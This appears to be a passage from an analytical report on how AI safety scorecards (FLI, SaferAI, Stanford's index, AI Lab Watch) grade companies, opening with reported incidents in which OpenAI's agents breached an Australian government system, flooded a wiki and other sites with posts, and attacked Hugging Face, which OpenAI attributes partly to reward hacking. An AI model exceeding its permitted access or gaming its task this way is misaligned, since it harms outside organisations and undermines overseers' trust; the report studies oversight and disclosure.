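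54 days to detect + 29 days to notify = 83 days

OpenAI sent the email to an address for security tips from the public. The agency's staff saw it almost 36 hours later in a daily check of the inbox, and the news reached the Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute nine days after the email was sent. The government was therefore responsible for some of the delay after 10 September, though a phone call from OpenAI to the right person would have avoided most of it.

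The company had a better opportunity to raise the breach on 1 September, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister. Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, which relays reporting by Guardian Australia, says the breach did not come up. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later apologised at a parliamentary hearing. TVN24's *OpenAI przeprasza* reports that he said staff had treated the breach as a technical problem and wanted to deal with their technical counterparts. The company told the inquiry that its first responses "fell short", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026).

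Kwon said OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests and notifies affected organisations before it fully understands what happened. The week before the hearing, he said, OpenAI told the government of New South Wales about another breach within 48 hours, much faster than 83 days. The breach also means that OpenAI's agents were still breaching government systems three months after the Hugging Face attack.

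### Incidents that outsiders reported first

Some of OpenAI's other incidents became public only because outsiders found them. On 4 September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that OpenAI's agents had left roughly 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a nearly abandoned German wiki for software developers. The next day, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

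OpenAI may have known about the agents for some time. Fortune (2026), reporting the researchers' findings, says the agents' activity stopped abruptly after visitors connected with OpenAI looked at the wiki. The researchers inferred that employees had noticed the agents and shut them down. If they are right, OpenAI corrected the problem without telling anyone outside the company, and a scorecard that relied on disclosures would have missed both the fault and the correction.

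Within days, Satter and Seetharaman reported for Reuters that the agents had used more than ten other websites for unauthorised messages. The reporters described this activity as closer to spam than to hacking. Later that month, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also interacted with US government websites in unexpected ways. Altman describes an "extensive and ongoing review" of how agents used the internet during training and testing in the Associated Press article *OpenAI Says Its Models Engaged With US Government Websites* (2026).

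Politicians were dissatisfied with OpenAI's openness. US Senator Blumenthal (2026) wrote to Altman about reports that the company had restricted independent auditing of its failures. Congressman Casar complained that it had not released the agents' logs as he had asked.

California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November. Grande (2026) reports in *Calif. Sues OpenAI Over AI Agents' Attacks During Testing* that the suit alleges at least 80 other cyber incidents. Inc. Russia adds that, according to the suit, OpenAI notified dozens of organisations and most of the cases never became public. OpenAI replied that all large AI developers face these risks and that the suit singles out one company. No court has tested the allegations yet.

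### Exposure and disclosure

FLI's three highest-graded companies are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and they or their parent companies account for every incident in the table. If the three companies with incidents were a random selection from FLI's nine, the chance that they would be the top three would be 1 in 84, or about 1.2%. Someone who only counted incidents might conclude that FLI gave its highest grades to the companies that deserved the lowest.

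One of two better explanations is that these companies run the most capable agents, and in very large numbers, so there are more opportunities for one to break into something. A company whose models can't find a new security flaw will have fewer such incidents, even if its monitoring is poor.

The other is disclosure. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching old records, and a company that never searched would have nothing to report. Anthropic also searched after the Hugging Face attack. Its head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the Australian inquiry that the company had examined hundreds of millions of records and found no similar breach of Australian government sites. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral have made no such reports, which could mean that nothing happened, that they didn't look or that they kept quiet.

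Suppose Tarn, the fictional company, runs 10 million agent tasks, checks them all and finds 20 breaches. Its rival runs 1 million tasks, checks a random 5% and finds one breach.

| | Tarn | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Breaches found | 20 | 1 |
| Tasks checked | 10,000,000 | 50,000 |
| Breaches per million tasks checked | 2 | 20 |

Tarn has 20 times as many known breaches as its rival, but the rival's rate is ten times as high. That rate is very uncertain because it is based on only one breach, so the rival should check more records.

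The same problem affects measures of speed. Searching old records turns up breaches that a company missed, and these usually have long detection times. If Tarn searches thoroughly and its rival doesn't, Tarn's average will look worse because the rival's slowest cases never enter the record. Scorers could reduce this bias by reporting breaches found through routine monitoring separately from those found in a later search.

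To compare these companies fairly, graders would need to know how many agent tasks each ran, how many of those involved internet access, how capable the models were and how many records each company searched. Companies would also have to use the same definition of an incident, since the posts on an abandoned wiki and the attack on Hugging Face differ greatly in severity. For each incident, graders would need the times of the first warning, the decision to act, the shutdown of the last copy and the first notice to anyone affected. To judge correctability, they would also have to assess public products separately from tests and compare faults that are similarly hard to correct.

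Some of this information may become available. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI will give four outside organisations, including METR, access to its internal models and monitoring systems. METR will assess the monitoring of OpenAI's largest training run of a particular kind, and all four may publish findings. OpenAI can still withhold some material, according to Inc. Russia. The assessments mainly concern models in development.

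Mandatory reporting would also reduce the advantage of staying quiet. Australian companies and foreign developers operating in Australia currently decide whether to disclose a breach by their agents. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* reports that the government has accepted a recommendation to make reporting mandatory and plans legislation for 2027. UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies* reports that a parliamentary committee has also asked for clear deadlines. OpenAI and Anthropic told the inquiry they would welcome a reporting law.

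### Which indicators gave a warning

No indicator clearly predicted that OpenAI would be slow to detect its agents' behaviour. FLI's indicator on internal monitoring was the closest, but it belongs to a domain where Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all scored badly. SaferAI also gave the three companies the same score for monitoring their safeguards, so neither index helps a reader decide which company to worry about.

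FLI's written advice was more specific than its grades. In its July report, FLI told OpenAI to evaluate the risks of using models internally "before broad internal use rather than after". The incident also involved an internal model, but it happened during a test, before any broad use by staff.

The evidence about the decision to act was mixed. SaferAI had given OpenAI a low score for its escalation procedures, but OpenAI's answer to FLI's survey was more reassuring because it mentioned staff on call. Staff were on call on 27 June, and they let the test continue. A drill with a realistic alert would have been more likely to show how they would respond.

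The clearest warnings were about notification. OpenAI had told FLI that it had no written policy of notifying outside authorities when a model exceeds its risk limit, and SaferAI scored OpenAI far below Anthropic and Google DeepMind for sharing information with other companies and governments. These items gave readers good reason to expect trouble when OpenAI needed to alert a government. When that happened, the company sent its notice to an inbox for public tips. FLI's B- for OpenAI's information sharing as a whole gave little sign of this problem.

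Such warnings are easy to find afterwards. SaferAI uses 65 criteria and OpenAI scored poorly on many of them, so some low scores were bound to match whatever went wrong. Even with a score of 90% for sharing information, Anthropic disclosed its evaluation breaches more than three months after they began, though it may have discovered them only shortly before disclosing them. To test whether the scores have predictive value, graders would have to say in advance which indicators should predict slow detection or late notice, then check them against incidents at many companies.

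### No revised scores by December

None of the scorecards appears to have revised its scores in response to these events by early December 2026. FLI's latest edition still seems to be Summer 2026. In October, Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) was still reporting the 2025 results of the Foundation Model Transparency Index. That index's incident indicators concern a company's main model and would probably miss a breach by an unreleased one.

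In December, the AI security company Gray Swan launched a tracker with 17 benchmarks of how models behave as agents, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. One benchmark covers reward hacking, in which a model exploits loopholes to score well without properly completing its task. OpenAI says this behaviour was a primary cause of the Hugging Face attack. Its newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had the lowest rate in the tracker, 0.8% across 25 scenarios, while Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash had 62.8%.

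A lower rate should mean fewer incidents to correct. It doesn't show whether OpenAI would now stop a test after the first alert, or how soon it would notify the organisation attacked by OpenAI's agents.

When FLI next grades these companies, its reviewers will have to decide how much weight to give incidents that occur in testing. The Summer 2026 edition set a precedent by including an Alibaba Cloud agent that misbehaved during training and crediting the company with handling it properly. If reviewers treat OpenAI's incidents the same way, they will need to grade the response separately from the harm. Otherwise, a company that searches its records and reports what it finds could score lower than a company that doesn't search.

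## Where the scorecards agree and how consistently they score

Together, FLI's index, SaferAI's ratings and the Foundation Model Transparency Index have 28 indicators about correcting a deployed model. The table groups these and the relevant parts of AI Lab Watch by the kind of evidence companies get credit for.

| Evidence | FLI | SaferAI | Transparency Index | AI Lab Watch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
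| Published policy | Risk Treatment; Risk Governance; commitments on incident reporting | All eleven criteria | Versioning and deprecation, enforcement process, user feedback, bug bounty, flaw reporting, safe harbor | Limits on releasing weights |
| Company's claim | Internal Monitoring and Control Interventions; survey answers on rollback | None | Change log, distribution channels, security incidents, misuse incidents, enforcement statistics, coordination with governments | Enforcement against misuse, identity checks, sharing of incident information |
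| Tested capability | None | None | None | None specific |
| Observed correction | Major Safety Incidents & Response; record of incident reporting | None | None | None specific |

Nineteen of the 28 indicators reward published policies, and seven reward a company's own account of what it does. Only FLI gives credit for observed corrections, through one indicator and part of another. No indicator requires a test that an outsider has checked.

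Some of these placements are debatable, since a change log may record a real rollback and FLI's survey includes questions about tests. The table leaves out the Berkeley assessment because press coverage of it gives no scores. It also leaves out the Centre for the Governance of AI's rubric because nobody appears to have used it on a real company.

The meaning of agreement between scorecards depends on their mix of evidence. If two scorecards based on published documents both rank OpenAI above xAI, this may show only that OpenAI publishes more.

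### Agreement among FLI's reviewers

The Future of Life Institute could use its reviewers' individual grades to measure how far they agree, but it publishes only averages, so outsiders can't do the same. For example, a company averages 2.0 whether three reviewers all give it a C or give it an A, a C and an F.

Publishing the individual grades would solve only part of the problem, because FLI's reviewers choose their own weights. Suppose one reviewer gives OpenAI a B for Current Harms and another gives it a D. They may have interpreted the incident record differently, or they may agree that it is poor but disagree about how much it should count against OpenAI's strong benchmark results. Readers couldn't tell which without grades for each indicator, which reviewers don't assign.

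Reviewers also don't all grade the same domains, and FLI doesn't report how many people graded each domain. Existential Safety has the lowest grades in the index, but this could partly be because stricter reviewers graded it. Comparisons between companies within one domain are less affected, as long as the same reviewers graded both companies.

The reviewers' comments show at least one disagreement. For Governance & Accountability, some found "not much to evaluate" at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers there. A reviewer who treats missing evidence as failure might give such a company an F, while one who treats it as neutral might give a D. The same difference could affect the grade of a company that leaves the rollback question blank.

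A rough calculation shows how much disagreement could matter. Suppose five people grade each domain and their grades typically differ from the average by 0.7, the distance from a C to a B-. If their errors are independent, the standard error (the typical error in an average) is:

One domain: 0.7 / √5 ≈ 0.31

Overall score: 0.31 / √6 ≈ 0.13

With that much disagreement, the 0.01 gap between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud would not be meaningful. The companies' order may be less uncertain than the disagreement suggests, since a reviewer who is strict with every company lowers all the scores together. FLI could settle this by publishing the number of reviewers and the spread of their grades for each domain, without saying who gave which grade.

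Stanford's index shows what outsiders can do with such information. Its two scorers agreed on 89.4% of 1,300 scores, but some of that agreement would have happened by chance. Companies had about 31 points out of 100 before they responded to their scores. If each scorer awarded points at that rate at random, they would agree on 0.31² + 0.69², or about 57%, of scores. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

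(0.894 − 0.57) / (1 − 0.57) ≈ 0.75

A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and 1 means perfect agreement, so 0.75 is fairly good. Stanford asks simple questions, such as whether a change log exists, which makes agreement easier. The figure covers all 100 indicators, and agreement on the twelve related to correction may be higher or lower.

Even when scorers are consistent, a company's score can depend on whether it responds to Stanford's emails. Companies gained an average of 9.7 points by responding to their first scores, while the scorers had disagreed on 10.6 points in every 100. A company that ignored the emails could therefore lose about as many points as it would if every disagreement went against it.

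### Changes across FLI's four editions

The first edition of FLI's index graded six companies, and later editions graded seven, eight and nine. In the first edition, Anthropic got a C and the others got a D+ or lower, with Meta failing, according to an *IEEE Spectrum* article quoted in the forum post *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*.

The indicators have changed too. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports 33 indicators in an earlier edition of the index. The Winter 2025 edition had 35. FLI kept all of these in Summer 2026 and added two, on safety incidents and military use.

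The panel went from eight reviewers to seven between the last two editions. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Jessica Newman left and Robert Trager joined, so six people served on both panels.

Three of seven companies answered the survey in Summer 2025, five of eight answered the next one, and five of nine the one after that. Cumming (2025) announced in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* that five companies had taken part in the Winter survey "for the first time". OpenAI, xAI and Z.ai had all answered before, so the phrase must mean that the total had never reached five.

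| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | −0.01 |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | −0.03 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | −0.07 |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | +0.22 |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | −0.24 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | −0.11 |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | −0.52 |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | −0.55 |
| Mistral | Not graded | 0.33 | — |

Axios reported xAI's fall from fourth place to seventh. The company returned no survey for the edition in which it fell. Answering the survey is itself an indicator, but with equal weights, losing full credit for it would explain only about 0.07 of the 0.52 points xAI lost.

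The indirect effect may have been larger. Sixteen of the survey's questions are about whistleblowing, which is part of the Governance & Accountability domain, and xAI's grade in that domain fell from a D to an F. FLI also found "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" at xAI in 2026, although the company had reported three full-time staff on its AI safety team in Summer 2025. Those people may have left, or xAI may have stopped telling FLI about them.

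But the missing survey can't explain everything. DeepSeek lost slightly more than xAI, although it had returned no survey for either edition. Z.ai answered both surveys, but its governance grade fell from a D to an F, as DeepSeek's did, and Alibaba Cloud's fell from a D+ to a D-. A decline this broad suggests that the 2026 panel may have been harsher about missing evidence. FLI could check by recalculating the scores for both editions with only the six reviewers who served on both.

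xAI's fall in rank also exaggerates the change in its position. In Winter 2025, the companies in fourth to eighth place were within 0.19 points of each other. Meta then gained 0.22, so xAI would have fallen to fifth even if its own score had stayed the same.

The two new indicators make Current Harms grades particularly hard to compare between editions. Of the eight companies in both editions, four got a better grade in 2026, two got a worse one and two stayed the same. Reviewers gave a single grade for the whole domain, so nobody can tell what grade a company would have received on the other seven indicators alone.

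Grades and comments don't always change in the same direction. Anthropic rose from a C+ to a B- for Safety Frameworks in the same edition where one reviewer wrote that its retreat "has undermined safety frameworks across the board". Other reviewers may have liked the framework's added detail, but averages can't show whether they did.

### OpenAI's C or C+

OpenAI's score of 2.28 is 0.02 below the cutoff for a C+. The Future of Life Institute's full report gives OpenAI both a C and a C+, while the institute's two-page summary and Axios give it a C.

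The C is probably the intended grade. FLI's summary table also lists each company's Winter 2025 grade, with an arrow if the grade has changed, and OpenAI's earlier C+ has a downward arrow. A C also fits FLI's apparent practice of rounding scores down. Rounding to the nearest letter would give OpenAI a C+, but would change five other companies' grades as well:

| Company | Score | Rounded down, as published | Rounded to the nearest letter |
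|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- |

Only Mistral would still fail. The results chapter gives both Anthropic and OpenAI a C+, which neither rule can produce.

In Winter 2025, OpenAI scored 2.31, just above a grade boundary. It then lost 0.03 points and received a lower grade, while Google DeepMind lost 0.07 and kept its C. A reader who compared only the letter grades would miss Google DeepMind's larger decline.

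A single reviewer could have kept OpenAI at a C+. If all seven graded a domain and one of them had given OpenAI a full letter more, its overall score would have risen by:

1.0 / (7 × 6) ≈ 0.024

That would raise 2.28 to about 2.30. With fewer reviewers in the domain, each one's grade would count for more. Replacing two panel members with one could easily have moved OpenAI's score by 0.03 without any change at the company.

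The Future of Life Institute's report contains other slips:

- It says the index covers eight companies, then names nine.
- It describes a 35-question survey, but the four parts listed in its contents add up to 34, and it cites a question 44.
- Its key findings say that no company exceeds a C- for Existential Safety, when the best grade in the table is a D+.
- It mentions the 2023 and 2024 editions of Stanford's transparency index as related work, but leaves out the one from December 2025.

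None of these errors affects a score, but they suggest that nobody checked the report closely. That matters more for the grading sheets, where FLI appears to have printed Z.ai's emergency response answers under Alibaba Cloud's name.

### SaferAI's scores over time

A company's SaferAI score can change because the company rewrote its framework or because SaferAI changed how it grades. SaferAI publishes its reasoning, which makes it easier to tell which happened.

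SaferAI stopped counting research papers and model reports after its first ratings, in October 2024. In its next ratings, in July 2025, Anthropic and Google DeepMind both scored lower, and OpenAI overtook Google DeepMind for second place. SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, said Google did some good safety research but made few solid commitments in its policies. A company like that loses credit when a scorecard stops counting research, so its lower score isn't good evidence that it became less careful.

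The July 2025 ratings and those in Stelling and colleagues' paper are easier to compare, since SaferAI graded frameworks both times:

| Company | July 2025 | Paper |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 33% |
| Meta | 22% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 20% |
| xAI | 18% | 16% |

The scores for Anthropic and OpenAI provide the best check on SaferAI's consistency. The paper grades the frameworks that Anthropic published in May 2025 and OpenAI published in April 2025, so the July ratings probably covered the same texts. Anthropic's total changed by one percentage point, which may be due to rounding, and OpenAI's did not change. This suggests that SaferAI's totals are fairly stable when the text stays the same, although SaferAI would have known its earlier scores when it assigned the later ones.

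xAI's total changed by only two percentage points, but the scores within it changed much more. Its risk identification score rose from 5% in a July 2025 sheet to 22% in the paper, which alone would have added about four points to its total. If the sheet matches SaferAI's own July ratings, xAI must have lost about 25 percentage points across the other three dimensions to finish two points lower overall.

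xAI's revision of its framework probably explains some of that loss. Stelling and colleagues note that the company's draft included specific capability thresholds, which it removed from the final version in August 2025. A month earlier, it had released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds in cybersecurity tests.

The paper exists in at least two versions, which give the same overall scores for these five companies but different scores for an imaginary company that matches the best score on every criterion. That company scores 54% in one version and 51% in the other, which has an extra "AI" in its title. The difference comes entirely from risk analysis and evaluation, where it scores 39% in the first version and 28% in the second.

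The 39% figure looks more plausible. OpenAI scored 28% in that dimension, so the lower figure would mean OpenAI matched or beat the other eleven companies on almost every criterion that counts there. The two versions also give different governance scores for Google DeepMind, 12% and 11%. These differences are small, but anyone citing the paper should say which version they used.

SaferAI updated its ratings again in July 2026, according to FLI. By then, Anthropic had published version 3 of its framework, Google DeepMind version 3.1 and Meta a second version. Any difference between the 2025 and 2026 totals would therefore combine the effects of the new frameworks with any changes in scoring.

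SaferAI could separate improvements in a company's framework from changes in scoring by also scoring the new framework under the old method. Suppose the fictional company Tarn scored 30% in 2025 and 32% in 2026. If its new framework would have scored 36% under the 2025 method, the framework improved by six points and stricter scoring took away four, so the published rise of two points would understate the improvement.

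### Comparing the rankings

Five companies appear in the Future of Life Institute (FLI) index, SaferAI's ratings and Stanford's index: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind (which Stanford lists as Google), Meta and xAI. FLI's Safety Frameworks domain is the natural one to compare with SaferAI's ratings because both cover published frameworks. The Winter 2025 edition of FLI's index, which uses evidence up to 8 November 2025, is the closest in date to SaferAI's paper.

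Companies with the same grade each get the average of the places they occupy. The three companies with a C+ occupy places 1 to 3, so each has a rank of 2. The two with a D+ occupy places 4 and 5, so each has a rank of 4.5.

| Company | FLI grade | FLI rank | SaferAI score | SaferAI rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2 | 34% | 1 |
| OpenAI | C+ | 2 | 33% | 2 |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | 2 | 20% | 4 |
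| Meta | D+ | 4.5 | 21% | 3 |
| xAI | D+ | 4.5 | 16% | 5 |

Spearman's rank correlation is 1 when two rankings match perfectly, around 0 when they are unrelated, and −1 when one reverses the other. To calculate it, subtract the average rank, 3, from every rank. Multiplying each company's two results and adding up the products gives 5. The squares of the results add up to 7.5 for FLI and 10 for SaferAI:

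5 / √(7.5 × 10) ≈ 0.58

This agreement is moderate and could easily be luck. If two of the five companies were picked at random to get the D+, the agreement with SaferAI would be at least this strong in two of the ten possible combinations, or 20% of the time.

FLI's Summer 2026 grades agree better with the same SaferAI scores, with a correlation of 0.90. They rank Anthropic first, then OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, which is SaferAI's order with Google DeepMind and Meta swapped. The frameworks had changed by then, which should have made the match with SaferAI's older scores worse. With only five companies, small changes in grades can change the correlation a lot.

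Even a perfect correlation between the two scorecards would not be independent confirmation, because FLI takes the domain's indicators from SaferAI and also uses evidence that SaferAI's team collected. If SaferAI's staff overlooked a passage in Google DeepMind's framework about incidents, FLI's reviewers could easily miss it too. The scorecards' similar criticisms of how the company would halt a deployment may come from a single reading of the framework.

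FLI also draws on other scorecards, using AI Lab Watch's record of companies' safety research in its Existential Safety domain and Stanford's safety benchmarks in its Current Harms domain. A reader who consults several scorecards may therefore see the same evidence more than once.

Stanford's indicators on post-deployment monitoring provide a more independent comparison, because a separate team gathered that evidence:

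| First ranking | Second ranking | Companies | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLI overall, Winter 2025 | Stanford's monitoring indicators | 7 | 0.85 |
| SaferAI overall | Stanford's monitoring indicators | 5 | 0.80 |
| SaferAI's five correction criteria | Stanford's monitoring indicators | 5 | 0.10 |
| SaferAI's five correction criteria | FLI's Current Harms grades, Summer 2026 | 5 | 0.10 |

The scorecards agree fairly well on which companies are better overall. The agreement almost disappears when SaferAI's scores include only the five criteria most closely related to correcting deployed models. Meta comes first on those criteria and Google DeepMind last, but Google DeepMind scores higher than Meta on both Stanford's monitoring indicators and FLI's Current Harms grades.

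Each comparison here involves very few companies, and none of these measures covers correction alone. The scorecards probably rank companies similarly because Anthropic and OpenAI publish a lot about safety, which helps them on most indicators in every scorecard. This general lead would produce similar rankings even if the scorecards disagreed about particular abilities. The high correlations at the top of the table are therefore not good evidence of which company could withdraw a faulty model.

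### Scope, measurement and weights

Investors face a similar problem with environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings of companies. In *Aggregate Confusion*, Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022) compared six agencies' ratings and found correlations between pairs of agencies from 0.38 to 0.71. They divided the disagreement into differences in scope (what an agency includes), measurement (how it judges something that others also judge) and weights (how much each item counts).

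Measurement accounted for 56% of the disagreement, scope for 38% and weights for 6%. These percentages may not apply to AI scorecards, which cover far fewer companies. Nobody can calculate equivalent figures for FLI, because it has no scores for individual indicators. But the same three categories help explain why the scorecards differ on correction.

Some of the differences arise because the scorecards cover different things. Press reports about Grok's images, for instance, could affect xAI's grade from FLI but not its score from Stanford. FLI and AI Lab Watch both rank Google DeepMind above Meta (AI Lab Watch gave them 20% and 5%), but Stelling and colleagues put Meta just ahead overall. They attribute this to scope, since the other two scorecards also consider evidence such as safety research and model reports. They add that Meta makes more explicit commitments on modelling risks and monitoring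 models after release, while Google DeepMind's wording leaves it more discretion.

That explanation works for the overall scores, but FLI also graded Google DeepMind a full letter above Meta for Safety Frameworks, a domain with much the same scope as SaferAI's ratings. Weights could explain the order. FLI's four indicators in this domain correspond to SaferAI's four dimensions, and SaferAI's scores show where each company is stronger:

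| Dimension | Anthropic's lead over Google DeepMind | Google DeepMind's lead over Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 4 | −1 |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 0 | −6 |
| Risk treatment | 14 | 7 |
| Risk governance | 38 | −4 |

The table gives the leads in percentage points. SaferAI's equal weights put Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind. If a reviewer gave risk treatment slightly more than a third of the weight and divided the rest equally, Google DeepMind would move ahead.

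Weights cannot explain the size of the gaps, though. Google DeepMind beats Meta only on risk treatment, where it trails Anthropic by twice as much as it leads Meta. Under any weights that put Google DeepMind ahead of Meta overall, it is therefore at least twice as far behind Anthropic as it is ahead of Meta. In FLI's grades, Google DeepMind is closer to Anthropic than to Meta. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both got a C+, so they are less than 0.4 points apart, while Google DeepMind's lead over Meta must be more than 0.6.

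Assuming that percentages convert evenly into grade points, FLI's reviewers must therefore have judged at least some of the frameworks differently from SaferAI's scorers, even though FLI had SaferAI's indicators and evidence. Publishing FLI's weights would not remove this difference in measurement.

Incident reporting has a clearer measurement problem. SaferAI gives Anthropic 90% and OpenAI 10% for sharing information with other companies and governments, but Stanford gives the two identical scores on both of its incident indicators. SaferAI checks what a company has promised to share, while Stanford checks what it has disclosed, so a company could do well on one measure and badly on the other.

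Berg and colleagues also found that an agency's overall opinion of a company influences how it scores the company on particular items. FLI's reviewers could have this bias, since they know the companies well and give one grade to a whole domain. A reviewer impressed by Google DeepMind's research might read a vague promise in its framework more generously than the same words from Meta. SaferAI's scorers could have the same bias, but they have to quote the text and explain each score. FLI could test for the bias by giving some reviewers extracts from the frameworks with the companies' names removed, although experts would probably recognise many of the extracts.
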